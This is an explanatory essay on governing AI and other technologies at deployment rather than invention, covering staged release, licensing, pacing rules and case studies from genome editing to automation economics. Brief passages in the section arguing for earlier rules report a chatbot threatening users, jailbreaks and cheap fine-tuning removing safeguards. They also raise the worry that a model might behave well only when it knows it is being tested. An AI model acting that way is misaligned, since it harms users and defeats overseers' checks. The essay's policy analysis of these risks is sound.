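# Governing the deployment of a technology separately from its invention: staged release, licensing and limits on speed

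## The stages from invention to wide use, and where rules can apply

Governing deployment separately from invention means leaving people largely free to discover and build new things, and applying rules when those things come into use. Most countries treat medicines roughly this way. A chemist can make a new compound without asking the drug regulator, but a company needs the regulator's approval to sell it as a treatment. Many proposals for governing artificial intelligence (AI) would similarly let companies and universities continue their research, but control who may use the results, for what purposes and how soon.

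*Invention*, or research, means producing a new method or capability, before anyone outside the organisation that developed it relies on it. *Deployment* means putting a technology to real use, where it affects people or systems beyond the experiment. The case for governing the two separately starts from the observation that most of a technology's benefits and harms come with use. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor build on this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay arguing that policymakers should treat AI like earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity. They see a long causal chain between a rise in AI capability and any effect on society, with many points where people can intervene, so they worry less than others do about the pace of capability research.

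### Invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion

Economists usually describe that chain as invention, innovation and diffusion. The Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter deserves only part of the credit he usually gets for this sequence, as Godin shows in *Invention, Diffusion and Linear Models of Innovation* (2013). Schumpeter distinguished invention, an act of intellectual creativity that he considered unimportant to economic analysis, from innovation, a firm's economic decision to apply an invention. But he used the word "diffusion" only once. The sequence of invention followed by diffusion came from American anthropologists of the 1920s, who were trying to settle whether similar customs in distant societies had arisen separately or spread from one source. Economists wrote their own versions around 1950, and Edwin Mansfield's 1968 version became the convention.

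Schumpeter's distinction between inventing something and putting it to use is the useful part of this history for anyone writing rules. An invention can go unused for decades until somebody decides to use it, and a law can regulate that decision.

In 1962, the sociologist Everett Rogers described the same process from the user's side. *Adoption* is the decision of one person or organisation to take up a technology, which Rogers divided into awareness, interest, evaluation, trial and adoption itself. *Diffusion* is the spread of a technology through many such decisions, from a few early users to groups, firms and whole countries. The anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski had already argued that people never simply copy what they borrow but always rework it. If he was right, an inventor cannot work out a technology's effects by studying the invention alone, because users will change it.

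Narayanan and Kapoor apply the scheme to AI. A review in Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, gives an example in which a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on that model is an innovation, and the tool's adoption by large numbers of law firms is diffusion. The AI company, the software vendor and the law firm each make the decision at a different stage, so a rule has to specify which of them it binds. In slides for a talk on the essay, Narayanan splits diffusion in two and gives each stage its own kind of evidence.

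| Stage | AI example | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Invention: methods and capabilities | Large language models | Benchmarks (standard tests) |
| Innovation: products and applications | A code editor with AI built in | Uplift studies, which measure how much the tool helps people |
| Diffusion: early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys |
| Diffusion: adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators |

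Deployment begins somewhere in the second row, when a product is first used for real work, and it is easy to confuse with diffusion. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor noted that almost a year after OpenAI had put "thinking" models (which reason at length before answering) into ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. The capability had been available all along, but use jumped only once OpenAI added a switch that chose the model automatically. Narayanan and Kapoor expect diffusion to stay slow for separate reasons, but they concede that deployment has become almost instantaneous. Households adopted the internet over years, as computers got cheaper and connections got faster, and learned as they went. A new AI capability can reach hundreds of millions of people at once, so deployment is now gradual only if someone decides to make it so.

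### One model, from training to general use

Suppose a company is training a large language model. During training, computers adjust billions of numbers, the model's *weights*, until it predicts text well. The company can stop at any moment, and so can whoever supplies its money or its chips. A government could too, but it may not know the training is happening. The engineers can forecast some of the model's test scores but very little about how people would use it. If the company deletes the weights, it loses little beyond the money spent on the training run, and its staff keep what they have learned.

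The next stage is internal testing, in which employees, and sometimes outside specialists, try to make the model fail or help with something dangerous. They learn how it behaves only under the conditions they thought to try. Retraining or shelving the model still costs little at this stage, and the decision is still the company's.

Then the staff begin to use the model for their own work, perhaps to write the company's software. This *internal deployment* counts as deployment because real systems now depend on what the model produces. People outside the company may not know about it. The company learns how the model performs on long, untidy tasks. It can withdraw the model in an afternoon, but the code the model wrote stays in place unless someone finds and removes it.

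With limited access, selected customers use the model through the company's servers, and the company sees requests its testers did not anticipate. The company can quickly cut off a customer or tighten a safeguard, and the customer can stop using the model, but neither can take back an email already sent or a decision already made on the model's advice.

Public release takes two forms, which differ greatly in how far they can be undone. If the company keeps the model on its servers, it can still withdraw the model, and a court or regulator can order it to. If the company publishes the weights for download (*open weights*), copies spread to machines it does not control, and neither the company nor any government can recall them. Publishing the weights is therefore a clear example of *irreversibility*, meaning that nobody can undo a step, or can do so only with great difficulty.

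The last stage is the spread through the economy. Firms redesign jobs around the model, other software comes to rely on it, and students grow up with it. By this point researchers can directly measure effects on wages, errors or learning. No single party can stop the spread, and a legislature that wanted to would face thousands of organisations that had already dismantled their old way of working.

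### The Collingridge dilemma

As a technology moves from invention to wide use, people learn more about its effects but become less able to change them. David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," he wrote, in a passage quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018). By the time the need is obvious, the technology is entrenched, and changing it has become expensive and slow.

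Entrenchment has several causes. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains that people and institutions adjust their behaviour around a technology, and that groups with a stake in its survival form around it. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), by Genus and Stirling, sets out Collingridge's longer list. Competition can increase entrenchment, because rivals all end up perfecting the same design and stop exploring others. Experts defend the choices they recommended. A technology is also hard to change if it has long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and its own specialised infrastructure. Collingridge also described a "hedging circle" in energy planning. Planners assume generous growth in demand and build enough supply to meet it, consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, and the forecast comes true.

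Genus and Stirling complain that writers constantly cite Collingridge's dilemma but seldom engage with the rest of his argument. Collingridge put little faith in better forecasting. He wanted people to make decisions with a low *control cost*, which he defined as the cost of applying a remedy if the decision turned out to be mistaken. Where nobody can estimate that cost in advance, he preferred options with low fixed costs. He also wanted societies to keep several technical options open and to favour many small units over a few huge ones, even at the loss of some economies of scale. On this test, a hospital that adopts an AI system has a low control cost if it keeps the staff who can do the work by hand, and a high one if it lets them go.

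*Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that Collingridge's dilemma is less binding in practice than its starkest version implies. Collingridge thought nuclear power showed the dilemma more strongly than any other technology. Yet the United States has had only one large-scale commercial reactor failure, at Three Mile Island in 1979, with a projected death toll of zero. (Chernobyl was far worse: about 35 people died soon afterwards, and projections put later cancer deaths at about 4,000.) Civil aviation has also been very safe for decades. In both industries, engineers could build in several layers of protection, and the risk was concentrated in standardised equipment or a small number of sites, run by competent operators. Pollution control has also gone fairly well, in this case because even a new type of engine emits familiar chemicals.

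The same article finds the record poorer where the risk depends on how people respond to a technology, or where the technology is a diffuse and loosely defined set of capabilities. General-purpose AI fits both descriptions well. Regulators let millions of dirty cars onto the road and successfully cleaned them up afterwards, but the article adds that catching up late works only where the damage builds gradually and can still be reversed.

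### The pacing problem

The *pacing problem* is the tendency of technology to change faster than the law. Technology Liberation Front treats the Collingridge dilemma as, in a sense, a restatement of it. The two overlap, but they differ in a way that matters for policy. A parliament that could legislate overnight would have no pacing problem, but it would still face the Collingridge dilemma because it would not know what to forbid when a new technology appeared.

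The lag has a political cause as well as a procedural one, because the people who benefit from an innovation can organise before those it harms know they are affected. *Social Control of Technological Risks* observes that the benefits tend to be immediate and concrete and to go to identifiable people, while the harms tend to be delayed, diffuse and shared.

Some scholars think people exaggerate law's lag behind technology, or at least misdescribe it. Nelson (2025), in *Disrupting the Disruption Narrative*, argues that companies create part of the gap deliberately. Uber entered cities where the rules for its kind of service were undefined, and ride-hailing firms argued that their use of software put them in a new legal category outside the taxi laws. Nelson also points out that much existing law covers AI. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission applied disability law to hiring software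 in 2022, and the Federal Trade Commission took action in 2024 against companies that used AI to deceive people, both without a new statute.

This correction is valid, and it means that "the law has not caught up" is sometimes a sales pitch. But it applies best to harms that legislators had already named, such as discrimination and fraud. An old statute helps less with a harm nobody had in mind when it passed, and Nelson herself accepts that AI may need new instruments, which governments would revise as they learn.

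### Buying knowledge before entrenchment

Governing deployment is an attempt to learn a technology's effects before it becomes hard to change. Laboratory work can reveal only some of those effects, because many appear only when people use the technology, and use also entrenches it. A few thousand users can find a great many faults while hardly anyone depends on the product. If somebody collects what those users find, and still has the authority to change or halt the product, the faults can be corrected with little disruption.

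Small trials do not reveal every kind of effect. Ride-hailing added to traffic congestion in some cities, which a trial with fifty cars would not have shown. Small trials also do not help much when the first release is irreversible, as it is when a developer publishes an AI model's weights.

The instruments are of three types. *Staged release* opens access in steps, by size of model, group of users or permitted use, with a check between steps. *Licensing* forbids an activity until an authority approves it, so the developer usually has to produce the evidence. *Pacing rules* limit how fast anyone may scale up, develop or use a technology, without banning it. They give defences, laws and habits time to adjust, even if nobody yet knows which of these will need to change.

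A pacing rule is worthwhile only if speed matters in itself, meaning that the same technology produces different harms and different winners when it is introduced faster or slower. Karl Polanyi made the classic argument for this in *The Great Transformation* (1944), where he called the rate of change "often of no less importance than the direction". His example was the English enclosures, in which landowners fenced in fields and commons and turned cropland into sheep pasture. Polanyi accepted that this was economic progress, since the wool trade it fed led to the cotton industry. But it also destroyed houses, jobs and local food supplies, and whether the people who lost them recovered depended on whether new work appeared before they were ruined. The speed decided nearly everything for former tenants, while landowners stood to gain at almost any speed. Polanyi credited the Tudor and early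 Stuart monarchs with slowing the process until it became bearable, and noted that rising employers resented the Crown's protective measures because these held them back.

Polanyi's claim that an unchecked pace of enclosure "might have been ruinous" remains a judgement, because he could not observe what would have happened without the Crown. His closest comparison was the Industrial Revolution, which he says brought far worse dislocation, but too much else had changed by then to isolate the effect of speed. It is easier to accept his more modest point that governments often cannot choose the direction of change but can sometimes choose its rate. CIPS's *The Rate of Change and the Role of the State* (2025), a commentary on Polanyi, adds that people who lose from rapid change organise and turn to the state for protection, as do the powerful interests on the other side. On that reading, the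 pace of a technology becomes a political question even if no rule governs it.

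## Should research be left free and only deployment regulated?

Licences, staged release and pacing rules can all leave research unregulated, and people disagree about whether they should. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, called for a six-month pause in training AI models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. The pause would have stopped work before there was a product to inspect. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Andrew Ng, the founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, argued against it in a public conversation, transcribed as *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause*. LeCun was "all for regulating products that get in the hands of people", but saw no point in regulating research and development.

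### The case for leaving research free

LeCun argued that restricting research would mainly reduce the knowledge people could use to make AI safer. Ng gave the recent example of language models. Early ones such as GPT-3 often produced toxic text, while later versions trained to follow instructions did so much less, and developers had found that remedy by building more models. LeCun also thought that much safety work had to wait until the systems it applied to existed, just as nobody can design seat belts for a car that does not exist.

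The seat-belt argument can also support a later pause. If people do their best safety work on systems close to the dangerous ones, then perhaps developers should approach that level, stop, and do the safety work. The AI-risk researcher Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, lists this among the reasons she had heard for not slowing AI down early.

A separate premise is that technologies harm people mostly through use, so rules on use can prevent most of the harm. Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, an essay for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, compares AI to a hammer. Courts punish people who attack others with hammers, but legislators have not written a special code for hammer makers. LeCun expected regulators to learn from small trials. If a trial revealed real harm, he thought they should stop the product but let the research continue.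 He said the first cars had poor brakes and no seat belts, and people added protections step by step. This reasoning is sound for harms that start small and appear early, but it is much weaker when the first accident could be very large.

Law can also define uses more easily than methods. Perault objects to bills that classify AI models by the mathematics used to build them. He points out that the basic internet protocols for web pages and email never came with regulatory duties, while the people and companies that used them remained responsible for what they did. LeCun predicted that future AI would have a different design from the chatbots of 2023. If he is right, a statute that described those chatbots closely would not cover their successors, whereas a law against fraud would apply whatever software the fraudster used. Perault does accept that prosecutors may need technical training and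 more money to enforce existing laws.

The last premise concerns freedom of inquiry. LeCun called the proposed delay "a new wave of obscurantism" and compared it to the Ottoman Empire's resistance to the printing press, which he blamed for the region's intellectual decline. The comparison fits his conclusion badly because the Ottoman authorities restricted the printing of books, which is a use of the technology, so the story is a warning about heavy-handed control of deployment. A better argument for the premise is that officials who police research must find out what scientists are working on and decide which questions they may pursue, usually while knowing less about the subject than the scientists do. Ng made roughly this complaint when he said that governments would be slowing a technology they did not fully understand.

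Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies, so it stands to gain if developers have fewer duties. Perault may still be right that rules on development would hurt startups more than large firms, but he gives no figures, and the firm's interest is a reason to want independent evidence. The firm has held the same position since. In *How Should AI Be Regulated*, an interview with its partner Martin Casado, it complains that uncertainty about regulation already discourages American developers from releasing open models and drives researchers towards Chinese ones.

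### Where the defenders draw the line

People who say "regulate use, not development" mean different things by "use". Perault means conduct, such as committing fraud or violating someone's civil rights with the help of AI. Ng (2023), in *Keep Open Source Free!*, means applications. He would regulate a medical device that uses a foundation model (a general model on which others build products) to deal with patients, but not the team that trains the model. LeCun draws the line earlier in development than either. He classed GPT-4 itself as product development, and compared AI products with drugs, aircraft and cars.

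These differences affect when a government could act. Under Perault's rule, it would prosecute the fraudster after the fraud. Under Ng's, it could also inspect the medical device before a hospital bought it. Under LeCun's, it could plausibly examine GPT-4 before the public got access, just as aviation authorities certify aircraft as well as punish reckless pilots. LeCun's classification also weakens his objection to the 2023 pause. If training GPT-4 was product development, training its successor presumably was too, and he conceded that stopping product development was at least debatable.

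### The case for rules that start earlier

A general-purpose model has too many uses for anyone to police them one by one. Ng compares AI with electricity, which has far more good uses than bad ones. Governments inspect power stations and wiring as well as punishing people who misuse electricity, because a fault at the source reaches every user, and AI models are similar. *Why we should regulate AI before development*, from the Centre for Future Generations, cites studies in which researchers removed a model's safeguards with a small amount of extra training, for as little as $200. Once the safeguards are gone, what people can do with the model depends heavily on what the developer built into it. Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, wants Britain to place binding rules on the handful of companies that make the most powerful models. He argues that the case for such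 rules still relied on hypothetical abilities in 2024, and that models have since gained those abilities.

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, raises several further objections. It notes that Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users and that people got round ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, although both companies had tested their products. These episodes support gradual release about as well as they support rules on research. Users found the faults, and the companies could correct them because the models ran on their own servers. The think tank's more serious objection is that a capable model might recognise that it is being tested and behave well only during the test. A check before release would then give false reassurance, and regulators would have good reason to intervene sooner.

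A dangerous model can also leak without anyone deciding to deploy it. In 2023 Meta shared a language model called LLaMA with approved researchers, and within weeks copies were circulating on the open internet. A rule on public release would not have applied, because Meta had not decided to release the model to the public. The Centre for Future Generations adds that developers may deliberately build dangerous models to study them, as virologists have made viruses more infectious for research. Someone could then steal a model that its developer never intended to release.

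Research also creates pressure to deploy. A company that has spent heavily on a model has investors who expect a return and staff whose careers depend on a launch, so the entrenchment that Collingridge described can begin before the model has any customers. LeCun, for example, described how OpenAI had turned from a fairly open research laboratory into a company that built products, mostly for Microsoft. Competition adds to the pressure. The Centre for Future Generations cites the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in 2018, after engineers had disabled an emergency brake for fear that the car would look overcautious beside its rivals. Uber was still testing the car, but because the test took place on a public road and put people outside the experiment at risk, it was already deployment for safety purposes.

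Grace argues that people restrain research far more often than the phrase "you can't stop progress" suggests. She lists valuable technologies that societies have held back out of concern for safety or ethics, including nuclear energy, fracking, human cloning and the genetic modification of people. She also points to penicillin as evidence that economic forces are weaker than people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious attempt to develop a drug from it until 1939, although bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year.

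Grace's list includes both slow research and slow uptake, so it only partly supports the case for restricting research. Nuclear energy and fracking are mostly examples of restraint in use. In one of her clearest examples of restrained research, US regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. That example also shows the risk of restricting research. Grace argues that people dismiss the idea of slowing AI too quickly, and her list is enough to show this. She does not claim to know that slowing AI would be wise.

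The Centre for Future Generations wants governments to decide which AI systems are too risky to build, and to demand safety guarantees from developers before work begins. But developers can say little about how a model will behave before it exists, so a regulator at that stage would face the Collingridge dilemma at its worst. Bans on a few narrowly defined kinds of system look more workable than a general duty to prove safety in advance.

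### Heritable genome editing, where the rule spares research

Heritable genome editing is a fairly clean test of separating research from deployment. Scientists change the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, so that the resulting person would pass the change on to any descendants. Researchers can edit an embryo in a dish and never let it develop further. One medical procedure, the transfer of an edited embryo to a womb, separates this research from clinical use.

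*Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* describes a 2015 international summit whose organisers, including experts from the American, British and Chinese academies, supported laboratory research on embryos and reproductive cells under legal and ethical oversight. They opposed heritable use of genome editing until scientists had settled the questions of safety and there was a consensus in favour.

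Three years later, one scientist crossed the line. Distillations' *The CRISPR Babies* (2025) recounts how news broke in 2018 that He Jiankui had edited human embryos with CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, and that twin girls had been born. According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *A New Startup Wants to Edit Human Embryos* (2025), he had altered three embryos to try to make the children immune to HIV, and he served three years in prison in China for illegal medical practices. Transferring an embryo is a distinct act, but it takes place in private, and in this case both the news and the punishment came after the births.

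In March 2019, 17 scientists and ethicists from seven countries responded by calling in the journal *Nature* for a temporary global moratorium. Eric Lander, then director of the Broad Institute, a genetics centre in Massachusetts, led the group. The other signatories included Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang, two of the main developers of CRISPR. Getz and Dellaire (2019), in *Moratorium on Human Genome Editing*, explain that the moratorium would cover the implantation of edited embryos and the creation of children from edited eggs or sperm. It would not restrict laboratory research or treatments that edit a patient's non-reproductive cells. Countries would join voluntarily, according to Progress Educational Trust's *Call for temporary ban on heritable genome editing in humans*. Yeager, in *Scientists Push for a Moratorium on Human Germline Editing*, reports that the US National Academies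 of Science and Medicine, Britain's Royal Society and the US National Institutes of Health backed the call.

Research then advanced much as LeCun would have predicted. Newer tools, called base editors and prime editors, rewrite DNA without cutting through both of its strands, so less goes wrong in the repair. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) describes a study of prime editing in non-reproductive cells in which researchers cut unintended insertions and deletions to fewer than one in every 500 edits. In June 2026 a team led by the geneticist Dieter Egli at Columbia University reported base editing in single-cell human embryos, without starting a pregnancy. The Broad Institute separates research from deployment in its licensing terms. Companies that license its CRISPR tools may not use them to edit the human germline, while non-profit laboratories need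 no written licence for their own research.

But this progress has also brought deployment closer. *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Nucleus Genomics, a company that screens embryos for would-be parents, supported Egli's research. Alexis Komor, a pioneer of genome editing, suggested that the team might have broken a "gentleman's agreement" among scientists, and called the work a gateway to enhancement. The entrepreneur Cathy Tie founded the first company to announce publicly that it planned to create gene-edited babies, Michigan Public (2025) reported in August 2025. That company, later known as Manhattan Genomics, closed in March 2026 after a dispute between its founders. Tie then started Origin Genomics. *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026) reports that by September the new company was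 trying to prove that the benefits of editing embryos outweigh the risks.

A company that needs customers for embryo editing has a reason to look beyond preventing genetic disease, the use that ethicists find easiest to defend. Couples who carry a genetic disease can usually have their embryos screened and choose a healthy one. Editing could help when every embryo would inherit the disease, but a 2019 analysis of 19 single-gene disorders, cited by Undark, estimated that this applies to fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States. There may be thousands of couples in this position in sub-Saharan Africa, where sickle cell disease is common, but they are an unlikely market for American startups. At a meeting of enthusiasts in Berkeley in 2025, the biologist and company founder Max Berry told the audience that germline editing was only for enhancement.

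Laboratory research also cannot settle the main safety question. An editing tool may change some of an embryo's cells and miss others, and clinicians can test only a few cells without destroying the embryo. They therefore cannot confirm before a pregnancy that every cell is as intended. The first children born from edited embryos would be the test of whether the edits are safe, and later generations could inherit any harmful ones.

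Professional bodies have responded by defending the existing line between research and clinical use. In May 2025 three gene and cell therapy organisations called for a ten-year global moratorium on heritable editing, which they considered too risky for clinical use (Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium*, 2025). They repeated the call that November because companies were trying to make the practice seem normal, according to ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025). Knoepfler, in *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries* (2026), also wants a temporary moratorium on heritable use, but he describes Egli's laboratory work as exciting and notes that some people oppose even that. In April 2026 it was still illegal in the United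 States and many other countries to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, though Undark reports concern that a company could move to a country with laxer laws. The separation between research and clinical use has lasted more than a decade with one known breach, but commercial pressure against it is growing.

### Solar geoengineering, where critics want to stop the experiments

Solar geoengineering would cool the Earth by reflecting a little more sunlight back into space, most plausibly with fine particles in the upper atmosphere. Harvard scientists planned a small outdoor experiment called SCoPEx, in which a balloon would release at most a couple of kilograms of mineral dust, too little to affect the climate, and instruments would measure how it behaved. In 2021 the team called off a preliminary flight in Sweden that would have released nothing, after objections from environmental groups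 and the Saami Council, which represents the region's Indigenous Saami people. Harvard ended the project in 2024.

Supporters of such experiments want to study the technology without deploying it. They fear that a government might one day use it in a crisis, and they want that government to have good data. Opponents think that research leads to use. In 2022 a group of academics proposed an international non-use agreement. Governments would refuse to fund the technology's development, ban outdoor experiments and grant no patents, but ordinary climate research would continue. The academics worry that experts and funders would come to have an interest in deployment, and that the prospect of a cheap remedy would weaken efforts to cut emissions.

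Containing the dust would not answer that objection, which is political. The objection is also hard to test, since nobody has deployed the technology at scale, though the example of the genome-editing companies supports it slightly. Small experiments also have a physical limit. They can show how particles behave, but the climate scientist Alan Robock and others have argued that weather varies so much that researchers could measure the effect on climate only with a release large and long enough to amount to deployment. Freedom to experiment on a small scale would therefore leave the most important questions open.

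### Recombinant DNA, where scientists paused the research itself

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. Some planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The experiment itself was the danger, because a technician might carry the modified bacteria out of the building in their body, even if nobody had chosen to deploy them.

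In July 1974 a group led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg publicly asked colleagues around the world to postpone the riskiest experiments, and as far as anyone knows they complied. The following February, about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume work with precautions matched to the estimated hazard. Low-risk work needed only ordinary laboratory care, while riskier work needed sealed facilities and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. They ruled out a few experiments altogether. The US National Institutes of Health issued similar guidelines in 1976 and later relaxed them as the feared accidents failed to happen. The conference ended the pause and replaced it with graded containment, although *Addressing Conflicts of Interest and Conflicts of Commitment in Public Advocacy* refers to an "Asilomar Ban".

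The pause was short and came at a convenient time, when relatively few laboratories could do the work, many of them depended on the same public funders, and there was no industry yet. Genentech, the first major company in the field, was founded in 1976. A voluntary halt would probably have been much harder to sustain once firms had products and shareholders.

Ng accepts the Asilomar limits on recombinant DNA as the one exception to his view that governments should leave technology alone. Pathogens could escape, he said, and not even the most powerful government can switch one off. He thought AI was different because he saw no realistic risk of its escaping for decades, and because governments can order companies to shut down their servers. But shutting down a company's servers does not stop stolen copies or models with open weights. Ng also campaigns against restrictions on open-source AI,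 though his reason for accepting the Asilomar limits also supports restricting some of it.

### When the separation is workable

Leaving research free and regulating only deployment seems to work mainly when deployment is visible, few people can deploy the technology, and experiments are harmless to everyone outside them.

| Case | Is the step into use visible? | Who could take it? | Could the experiment harm outsiders? |
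|---|---|---|---|
| Heritable genome editing | It is distinct, but a clinic can hide it | Skilled embryologists with access to a fertility clinic | No, while the embryo stays in the laboratory |
| Solar geoengineering | Yes at full scale, less clearly for large outdoor tests | Mainly governments | Hardly, at the scale of a few kilograms |
| Recombinant DNA in 1974 | No, since an escape would need no decision | Specialised laboratories, many with shared funders | Possibly, through infection |

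The danger of the experiment should probably count most, because if an experiment can injure bystanders, a rule on deployment comes too late, however visible the launch would have been. The other two conditions affect how well a government can enforce the line between research and deployment, and better inspection can partly make up for a weakness in either. Even when all three conditions are met, successful research creates pressure to deploy, so a rule that restricts only deployment also has to stay in force as more people want it lifted.

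A frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, satisfies the conditions only in part. Few companies can train one, and a public launch is easy to notice. But internal deployment can go unnoticed, and anyone with suitable computers can use a model with open weights. Experiments on a well-isolated model are usually harmless to outsiders. That is less certain if the model can reach other systems, if someone can steal it, or if the company uses it to build its successor, which is both research and deployment. Legislators who exempt research, as the European Union does in its AI Act, could make the exemption apply only while the developer can show that the model is contained.

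## Why the speed of deployment changes the outcome

In his account of the English enclosures, Polanyi argued that the speed of a change can affect how much harm it does and who suffers it. This also applies to new technologies, for four reasons. Workers, laws and defences adapt at their own rates, and a fast rollout may not give them enough time. Early choices become hard to reverse. People who can move first may gain at the expense of people who cannot. Democratic deliberation takes time, so a fast rollout may settle questions before the public has discussed them.

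### Workers, laws and defences adjust at their own rates

In a hypothetical case, a technology eliminates one million jobs however quickly firms introduce it, and 100,000 of the people who lose them can find new work each year. If firms introduce it evenly over ten years, 100,000 people lose their jobs each year and the same number find new ones, so the number out of work doesn't build up. If firms introduce it evenly over two years, 500,000 people lose their jobs each year while only 100,000 find work. At the end of those two years, 800,000 people are out of work, and it takes another eight years for all of them to find jobs. That adds up to about four million person-years of unemployment, or an average of four years for each worker who lost a job.

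| Length of rollout | People who can find new work each year | Peak backlog | Person-years of unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 100,000 | None | None |
| 10 years | 100,000 | None | None |
| 5 years | 100,000 | 500,000 | 2.5 million |
| 2 years | 100,000 | 800,000 | 4 million |
| 2 years | 200,000 | 600,000 | 1.5 million |

Stretching the rollout from ten years to twenty does not reduce unemployment further, because ten years is already slow enough. Doubling the rate at which people find work, through retraining or a stronger economy, would help more than stretching a two-year rollout to five.

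In this example, the fast rollout makes society richer sooner only if machines do the work better or more cheaply than people did. Over the decade, machines do four million more job-years of work under the two-year schedule than under the ten-year schedule, and people do four million fewer. The example simplifies real labour markets. Long unemployment can erode people's skills and make a backlog slower to clear, while a technology that raises incomes may create new jobs faster.

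In *Inefficient Automation*, Beraja and Zorzi (2024) ask whether a government should slow automation even if it cares only about efficiency, not equality. They model an economy with two kinds of occupation, one that firms can automate and one they cannot. Automation lowers wages in the first. Workers there can move to the second only when an opportunity comes up, and some are unemployed or retraining along the way. Those who move lose 18% of their productivity because not all their skills carry over. These workers expect to earn more later and want to borrow in the meantime, but lenders will not let them.

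Firms weigh present against future profits at the market rate of interest, but a worker who has just lost income and cannot borrow values a dollar today far more highly than that rate implies. Firms have no reason to take this into account, so they automate too much in the early years, when displaced workers are shortest of money. A temporary tax on automation restores some of the income workers lose in those years.

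Beraja and Zorzi fitted a richer version of the model to the American economy from 1980 onwards, when routine occupations employed 56% of workers. Automation gets halfway to its final level in 16 years without intervention and in 22 years under the best policy. That policy is a tax on investment in automation, which starts at roughly 5%, rises to about 7% over a decade and falls to almost nothing by year 25. Workers in the automated occupations gain the equivalent of 0.80% of their consumption, while other workers lose 0.19% and new generations lose 0.08%. The overall gain is 0.20%.

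That is a modest gain for a fairly large change in speed, and it leaves some people worse off. The gain stayed between 0.19% and 0.29% when Beraja and Zorzi varied their main assumptions, but they had estimated it at 4% in an earlier working paper version of the study, so the direction of the result is more trustworthy than its size. The published model describes the automation of routine jobs over several decades. In some of their experiments, slowing down had a larger benefit when the wage gap between the two kinds of occupation opened faster than it really had. If AI displaces people faster than industrial robots and office software did, the case for slowing it would presumably be stronger.

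Laws can fall behind in a similar way. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, and automated high-speed trading probably played a part. Regulators responded with new circuit breakers, which briefly halt trading after a sharp price move. These small-scale pacing rules leave the trading programs in place but give people a few minutes to work out what is happening.

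Defenders against misuse need *adaptation time*, the period between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability. Suppose an AI model becomes good at finding flaws in software. A hospital has to learn of each flaw, obtain a repair, check that it does not break anything and install it on every machine, while an attacker needs only one unrepaired machine. Narayanan and Kapoor, who are generally sceptical of restrictions on AI, accepted in May 2026 that checks before a model's release could give defenders more time to prepare if companies did them well. They doubt that anyone can extend the period for long, because the core techniques of AI are widely known and rivals can match the best models within months, whereas nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They also object that restrictions deny a useful tool to the many people who would never misuse it. On their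 account, a delay lasts months at most, so its value depends on what defenders do in that time.

### How far diffusion limits its own speed

Workers may not need a rule to protect them, because organisations already adopt new technology slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that general-purpose technologies take decades to spread, and their main example is electricity. Nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, electric motors had made little difference to productivity. Factory owners gained little from electric power until they rearranged their buildings around production lines, which also required them to hire, train and manage people differently. AI software can reach everyone overnight, but people still have to change how they work before it makes much difference.

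Narayanan and Kapoor think headline adoption figures are misleading. By August 2024 about 40% of American adults were using generative AI, which produces text, images or code, but its use accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. Bick and Blandin, two of the economists behind those figures, found that workers had adopted generative AI as fast as they once adopted the personal computer. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that this comparison ignores how much people use each technology, and that a personal computer was an expensive purchase while trying a chatbot costs almost nothing.

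American surveys from late 2025 and 2026 show why both sides can find support.

| What the survey measures | Share | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that use AI in any business function | 18% | End of 2025 |
| The same, counting each firm by its number of employees | 32% | November 2025 to January 2026 |
| Labour force working at firms that have adopted AI, according to executives | 78% | November 2025 |
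| Workers who use generative AI for their job | 45% | April to June 2026 |
| Working hours saved by generative AI | 2.2% | January to March 2026 |

Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a note published by the Federal Reserve, thinks a considerable share of the gap between the 18% and the 78% probably comes from whether a survey counts firms or their employees. Most American firms are tiny, but firms with at least 250 employees employ more than half of all workers and are the most likely to use AI, so counting firms gives a lower figure than counting employees. However, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, weights firms by employment and still reaches only 32%. Much of the remaining difference probably comes from other causes Allen lists, such as question wording and the pressure on executives to say that they use AI.

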